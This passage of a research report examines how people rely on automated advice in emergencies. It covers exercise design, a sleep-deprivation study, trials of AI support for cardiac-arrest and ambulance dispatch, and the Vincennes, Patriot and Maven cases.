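The guideline in the example points to another difference, the organisation's rules on overriding the system. In an exercise, a participant can usually reject a recommendation with a click or a remark, but at work they may have to write a justification or wake a supervisor. Each extra step gives a busy person a reason to accept the advice. If the rules instead require a second signature before anyone acts on a recommendation, people will be slower to follow it. An exercise that leaves out these steps measures reliance on the AI under different rules from those that apply at work.

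One of the easier remedies is to copy the real rules, so that participants fill in the same form, wait for the same supervisor and leave the same record as they would at work. To study the effect of blame, researchers could tell half the teams that they will have to defend their decisions before a mock inquiry, then compare how often each half accepts right and wrong advice. This study should be kept separate from training exercises, because people who fear an inquiry are less likely to admit mistakes and learn from them.

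### Does tiredness make people trust the machine?

Most exercises take place in office hours, but floods and fires often last through the night, when responders may be tired. The Berlin laboratory found that tired people checked the AI's recommendations more and relied on them less.

Thirty-two engineering students worked with the simulated life-support system in two sessions a week apart. The day session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the night session ran from 4 to 8 a.m., after the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half did the day session first. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis towards the end of the second session, so 16 students saw it during the day and 16 at night.

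| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

The difference between 7 and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance (an exact test gives p = 0.04), although the groups were small. The researchers think the tired students knew they might make mistakes and took more care to compensate. This took more effort, by the students' own account, and slowed their responses to one of the extra tasks.

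Tired crews may still rely too much on AI. The students had only a few light tasks besides the main one, and the researchers suggest that the extra checking may occur mainly when people have little else to do. A flood team at four in the morning may have ten phone calls waiting. The students also rated their sleepiness after every block of work, which reminded them that the experiment was about tiredness. They had lost one night's sleep, whereas a crew may lose sleep several nights in a row.

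Designers could hold part of an exercise at the end of a real night shift, with a realistic workload. They should record how the team handles its other tasks as well as its decisions about AI advice. A tired team might check every recommendation but fail to answer the radio, and a researcher who looked only at overreliance would think the team was doing well.

### After months of correct advice

Many participants in an exercise are using the AI for the first time or have had only an hour's introduction, while a duty officer in a real emergency may have used it every day for a year.

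If 1% of an AI's recommendations are wrong, an officer who receives ten per shift has about a 60% chance of getting through a five-shift week without a wrong one. Skipping the checks will therefore usually do no harm that week, which makes it tempting to skip them the next. The two-hour Berlin test was too short to show how much this temptation reduces checking.

Routine use might also weaken the skills that people need to spot an error. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) found that pilots who used automation kept their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Whether they kept the mental skills for flying by hand seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. Likewise, a flood manager might still be able to read a gauge but lose practice at working out what the reading means for the town downstream.

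Both arguments suggest that exercises with new users understate overreliance. But long use can also teach people what an AI is bad at. For example, an officer may have seen it recommend the same flooded underpass three times. People only learn this way if they find out about the errors, and a poor recommendation may go unnoticed if the flood never arrives.

To find out which effect is stronger, a service could test the same staff before it introduces an AI, a month later and a year later. It would need different planted errors each time and a comparison group without the AI, since staff also gain a year's experience of the job. The service could instead plant a few errors during ordinary shifts. This would remove most of what makes an exercise artificial, including participants' knowledge that they are in one, but it could be dangerous. Somebody who knew about the error would have to be able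 to stop the order before a crew acted on it, and the service would have to suspend the test as soon as a real emergency began.

### What can a better exercise measure?

Compton and colleagues argue that wargames are valuable mainly for what people do when something unexpected happens. They worry that players who face an algorithm will try to "beat the machine" instead of thinking about their opponent. Exercises with an AI adviser have a similar weakness if players treat its errors as a puzzle. But an emergency service can't put off studying the adviser's rare failures until they happen in a real emergency, and it can repeat them safely only in an exercise.

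Longer simulations address several of these problems. If ten teams each handled 300 recommendations over a few days, they would encounter about 30 errors in total, assuming a realistic error rate of 1%. They would have time to become bored, tired and used to the AI, and for long stretches they would have no special reason to expect an error. Thirty errors would still give only a rough estimate of overreliance. Few services could spare the staff, so this is more practical as a joint research project than as annual training.

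An emergency service can learn things by running an AI silently beside live operations that it can't learn from an exercise. The AI receives the same data as the staff and records its recommendations, but nobody sees them at the time. The service can later compare them with what the staff did and what happened. It can then estimate realistic error rates for the AI and for the staff working alone, collect real errors to use in exercises, and judge whether staff have good reason to rely on the AI.

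Silent running can't measure reliance, because nobody sees the AI's advice. Advice that nobody followed is also hard to grade. If the AI advised closing a bridge that the staff left open, and no one was hurt, experts still have to decide whether closing it would have been right.

A service could combine the methods. Suppose 30 of 3,000 silent recommendations are wrong, which gives an AI error rate of 1% (95% interval 0.7% to 1.4%), and a team in an exercise follows 2 of 20 wrong recommendations. If the service expects 10,000 recommendations a year, about 100 will be wrong, and at that rate staff would follow about 10 of them. But given the uncertainty in the exercise result alone, the number could be anywhere from about 1 to 32, and staff may also behave differently at work. Because the service's estimate of the AI's error rate is much more precise than its estimate of how often staff follow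 wrong recommendations, it would learn more by spending next year's research budget on studying staff.

Differences between two groups in the same exercise may carry over to real emergencies even when the rates do not. If officials accept 20% of bad advice with one display and 10% with another, the rates in a real emergency might be 40% and 20%, and the second display would still be the better choice. Similarly, the Dutch flight experiment gives a reason to vary pilots' training, even though it doesn't show that 80% of conventionally trained pilots will fail to reach a runway.

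This reasoning fails if the change in conditions affects one group more than the other, as happened in the Berlin sleep experiment. Students with the more automated aid diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day, while those with the simpler aid were at first slower at night. But when both groups had to work without an aid at the end of the session, those used to the more automated version had much more trouble at night than by day. A daytime test would not have shown the aid's extra benefit at night or the extra difficulty of then working without it. A service should therefore repeat the comparison under at least one condition it expects to matter, such as a night shift or a much lower error rate, before choosing a display based on an exercise.

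## What does reliance on automated advice look like in real emergencies?

In two Scandinavian trials, researchers showed dispatchers an AI's advice during some real emergencies and hid it during others, so we can compare what dispatchers did with and without it. The military evidence is much weaker and comes mostly from investigations of disasters and reports about how fast new systems work.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

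When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest and tell the caller how to start CPR. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran a machine-learning model on recordings of 108,607 calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service, 918 of them about a cardiac arrest. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers had recognised 72.5%. The model was also faster, with a median recognition time of 44 seconds compared with 54 for the dispatchers. But only 20.9% of the calls it flagged were cardiac arrests, compared with 33.0% of those the dispatchers flagged.

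In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) connected the model to live calls for 16 months to find out whether it would help people. Every second, the model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly chose whether to show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or record the alert but keep it hidden. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or follow it by immediately sending both an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board.

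The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). They were also about as fast either way, recognising an arrest on average 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one.

The researchers chose the trial's size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, the gap between the model and the dispatchers in the earlier study. But the trial included only arrests that the model had recognised, which were probably easier for dispatchers to recognise too. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without alerts, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, less than the trial was designed to detect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2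 points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so the alerts may have prevented most of the possible misses or none of them.

The hidden alerts also allow a rough estimate of underreliance. Without help, dispatchers in the visible group would probably have missed about 30 of their 318 arrests. They missed 22, so they seem to have used the advice in about 8 of the 30 cases where they needed it. That is underreliance of about 73%, close to the 77% among trauma clinicians who watched videos. With so few cases, the similarity may be due to chance, but the trial gives no reason to think that the clinicians ignored good advice only because their patients weren't real.

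### Why didn't a better model help more?

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers often did not comply with the alerts, and wrote that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the system. Z-Inspection, an initiative that assesses AI systems, suggests two possible reasons but had not tested either. Dispatchers may have distrusted the alerts, particularly if managers had introduced the system as a way to catch their mistakes. Or they may not have paid enough attention to the screen. These problems would need different remedies, because reassuring dispatchers about the alerts would not help if they hadn't noticed them.

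Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, since 2,122 of the 2,581 in the visible group (82%) were false. That is about five alerts a day across the whole centre, four of them false. Like the flood system in the earlier worked example, the model detected most emergencies, but most of its alerts were false because most calls don't involve a cardiac arrest.

It might still have been right to follow every alert. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had seen and followed all the alerts in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. By the cost-loss rule, following the alerts makes sense if the harm from an extra response is less than about one twenty-eighth of the benefit of recognising an arrest. The answer could change during a shift, because sending an unnecessary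 ambulance does little harm when ten are free but may do a lot when only one is left.

The trial provides much less evidence about overreliance. Its main analysis excluded false alerts. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response in about 65% of calls with a false alert, but this figure includes calls where the alert was hidden from them, so they must have decided on many of these responses on their own. A breakdown by group would show whether they sent this response more often when they could see the alert, which would mean the system was leading them to send crews unnecessarily.

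The trial also could not detect omission errors. Dispatchers might have assumed nothing was wrong when the screen showed no alert, but the comparison excluded calls in which the model detected no arrest. A later analysis of the model's errors found that it often missed arrests when callers described misleading symptoms, said the patient was breathing normally or faced a language barrier. Dispatchers probably find these calls difficult too, so an omission error is most likely when the caller has also misled the dispatcher.

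### One ambulance and two patients

Few studies have followed up the Copenhagen result with another field test. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish one. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of these tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

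The Swedish trial in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often dispatchers at two centres followed the advice over nearly four years. It covered moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for it. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. The computer then randomly either marked the patient with the highest risk score or hid the scores. In either case, the dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls.

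| | Scores hidden | Top patient marked |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 585 | 660 |
| Sent the ambulance to the model's top patient first | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Sent it to the patient with the worst vital signs first | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

The researchers judged each choice by the vital signs that ambulance crews recorded on arrival, and counted either choice as correct if the patients were equally ill. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers without the scores did only slightly better than chance at a very difficult task. The marking raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

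Dispatchers clearly relied on the advice. Without it, they chose someone other than the model's top patient in 46.0% of cases. Marking that patient raised agreement by 26.9 percentage points, so it seems to have changed their choice in about 58% of the cases where they would have disagreed. In Copenhagen, the equivalent figure for correct alerts was about 27%.

But dispatchers don't seem to have distinguished good advice from bad. Spangler and colleagues calculate that always following the model would have been right 72.2% of the time, 9.7 points better than dispatchers did without the scores. If dispatchers had adopted a random 58% of the recommendations they disagreed with, they would have gained 58% of those 9.7 points, or about 5.7, and they actually gained 5.8. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that dispatchers did no better than chance at choosing when to follow the model, but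 there is no sign that overruling it helped.

The display showed dispatchers how confident the model was, marking high-confidence recommendations in red and low-confidence ones in orange. The high-confidence recommendations were right 78.5% of the time and the low-confidence ones 67.4%, but dispatchers followed them at almost the same rate, 81.7% and 80.3%. This may have been reasonable. If the model was still better than the dispatchers when its confidence was low, they had no reason to overrule a recommendation just because it was orange.

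The shorter decision time could mean that the marking settled unproductive debates, or that people discussed the patients less carefully. Spangler and colleagues hadn't planned to analyse decision time, and the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The trial also offers rare evidence about long-term use. The odds that a dispatcher would follow the model fell by an estimated 2% a month, whereas they might have risen if familiarity made people careless. The fall could be chance (p = 0.07), but a real and steady fall would have taken the rate from about 87% at the start of the trial to about 73% at the end. Perhaps dispatchers learned the model's weaknesses, or the novelty wore off.

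Dispatchers may have been keener to see the scores than the researchers wanted. They sometimes started a new comparison with the same patients without having sent an ambulance in the first. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons, almost all for this reason. The scores had originally been hidden in 200 of them, and the researchers suspect that some dispatchers were trying again in the hope of seeing the scores. The trial also ended early, with 1,245 decisions instead of the planned 1,500, because one of the researchers needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate its risk of bias as high. The improvement in choices is only just statistically significant, and a different random seed in the software that filled in missing vital signs could change that, but the rise in agreement from 54.0% to 80.9% is much too large to lose significance this way.

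Any of several differences could explain why the Swedish dispatchers used the advice more than those in Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers requested it by pressing a button when they were making their choice, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared while the dispatcher was talking to a frightened caller. Following the Swedish advice also required no extra ambulance, since one was already going to one of the patients, but a Copenhagen dispatcher who followed a false alert sent out crews unnecessarily. The Swedish patients were all low-priority, so dispatchers probably felt less certain of their own first choice. The Swedish advice also had a better record.

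A Canadian team plans to test AI support for recognising cardiac arrest on live calls in several centres. According to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?*, staff will work with the AI during some periods and without it during others. When they use it, their screens will show how likely an arrest is and why. The researchers want to learn whether staff trust and use the system. They will also measure patients' survival, which would show whether any extra reliance helped patients.

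### What did the crew of the Vincennes reject?

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and helps the crew decide which to attack. Kahn and colleagues treat the disaster as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

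The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which came from an inquiry led by Rear Admiral Fogarty, describes a different kind of mistake. The inquiry found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Flight 655 was climbing at low speed on a civilian route. The crew believed it was descending at the speed of a fighter, possibly to attack them. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, then ordered the crew to launch two missiles.

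The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains how part of this confusion arose. Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. The Aegis computer matched the two ships' tracks and began using the number from the Sides, 4131, for Flight 655. It gave the airliner's old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

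In this exchange, Rogers received correct information about another aircraft and had no obvious reason to doubt it. He didn't reject correct information about the airliner, so an official who has learned to trust software more would make the same mistake. A display that made the change of number hard to miss might have prevented it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced changes to the displays as well as psychological testing for Aegis operators.

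Carlson, the commander of the other ship, the Sides, may also have had too much confidence in Aegis that day. He had correctly concluded from the aircraft's steady climb and the absence of a fighter's electronic emissions that it was a civilian airliner. But he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own, so he didn't pass on his conclusion. No one can know whether Rogers would have listened if he had.

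### Patriot and Aegis crews

The usual counterexample to the Vincennes is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, during the Iraq war, although its operators were "in the loop". War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* warns against blaming such accidents only on automation bias. It says people can't realistically be expected to watch a machine for hours, then suddenly notice that it is wrong and take over. If that was the problem, a crew that had learned to be sceptical of Patriot might still have missed the error.

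*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, training, procedures and certification, and that these choices can make automation bias part of routine work. A crew that has always practised letting a system fire unless someone objects will probably intervene less than one that has to approve each shot, even if both crews trust the system equally.

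An exercise that tests individual judgment can't reveal much about a habit that the organisation has taught everyone. But comparing two services doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training, because a ship's crew and a land battery do different jobs and face different aircraft at different distances. CSET also notes that accidents remain possible even where efforts to reduce automation bias succeed, so a single disaster is weak evidence that a training programme has failed.

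Investigators learn a lot about the decisions that led to a disaster but usually little about similar decisions that ended well. If the Vincennes crew had correctly overruled Aegis ten times that year, an inquiry into Flight 655 might never mention it. So we can't tell from these cases how often crews accept wrong output or reject correct output, or whether Army crews rely on automation more than Navy crews do.

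Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident. Newer machine-learning systems can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those in their training data. Crews could in principle learn from an accident exactly which situation causes a rule-based system to fail, but a machine-learning system might repeat the error in situations nobody has identified.

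### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is American software that combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing reporting by Manson, write that US Central Command used it extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it had once taken, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

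Kahn and colleagues also describe earlier use of Maven by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues say the system cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but that is also the ratio between the two staff sizes, so the figure may describe a saving in people instead of time.

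Neither claim shows how often anyone overruled the software. Suppose a staff used to spend six hours gathering information about a target and ten minutes checking it, and software now gathers the information in one minute. If the staff still spend ten minutes checking, the process takes 11 minutes. If they cut the check to one minute, it takes two. Both times fit the description "minutes instead of hours", but only the shortened check suggests complacency.

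The number of rejected recommendations would help but wouldn't be enough. Officers might reject 1% because the software is nearly always right or because they barely look. To distinguish between these explanations, a military would need to record which recommendations officers rejected and why, and have reviewers who didn't know the officers' decisions assess a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations. Kahn and colleagues say that evidence on how militaries interact with AI is still limited, and that governments are still working out which methods best reduce automation bias.

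Michael Hay, a research psychologist for the US Army, also writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that we don't know the full extent of how automation bias will appear in Army units under the stress of combat. Speed may also change how a team works. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews using electronic checklists with automated cues followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists did. The crews with electronic checklists also talked less before deciding, which a log of approvals would not show.

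### Has anyone tested the same people in both settings?

None of these trials and investigations compares the same people's reliance in an exercise with their reliance at work. The Copenhagen and Swedish researchers studied dispatchers only on real calls, while the pilots who chose Hanover and the clinicians who watched videos of injured children made their decisions only in simulations. Comparing the two kinds of study can't isolate the effect of a real emergency, because the people, tasks and advice also differed.

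The Swedish system would suit a direct comparison between exercises and real work. Researchers could present past cases with known vital signs, in an exercise, to the dispatchers who use the system at work. The screen would again mark the top-ranked patient in a random half of the comparisons. Designers would not need to plant errors, since the model is already wrong in more than a quarter of cases. If the marking raised agreement with the model by 27 points at work and by 40 in the exercise, the exercise would be exaggerating reliance.

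With 300 marked and 300 unmarked comparisons in the exercise, researchers could estimate the gap between the two settings to within about 9 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if each dispatcher's decisions resemble one another. They would have to leave out cases a dispatcher might remember. They would also need to run the exercise during the same months as the live trial, in case reliance was changing over time.

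A comparison like this would be much harder for floods. A dispatcher makes many decisions in a shift, but a flood manager may decide on a major evacuation only once in several years. Flood managers can also follow advice partly or late. An official might open shelters at noon and order the evacuation at six, after the main road has flooded. In a study that recorded only the final decision, this official would count as having relied on the AI's recommendation. A useful study would also record when the recommendation arrived, when the official acted on it and what the official was waiting for.
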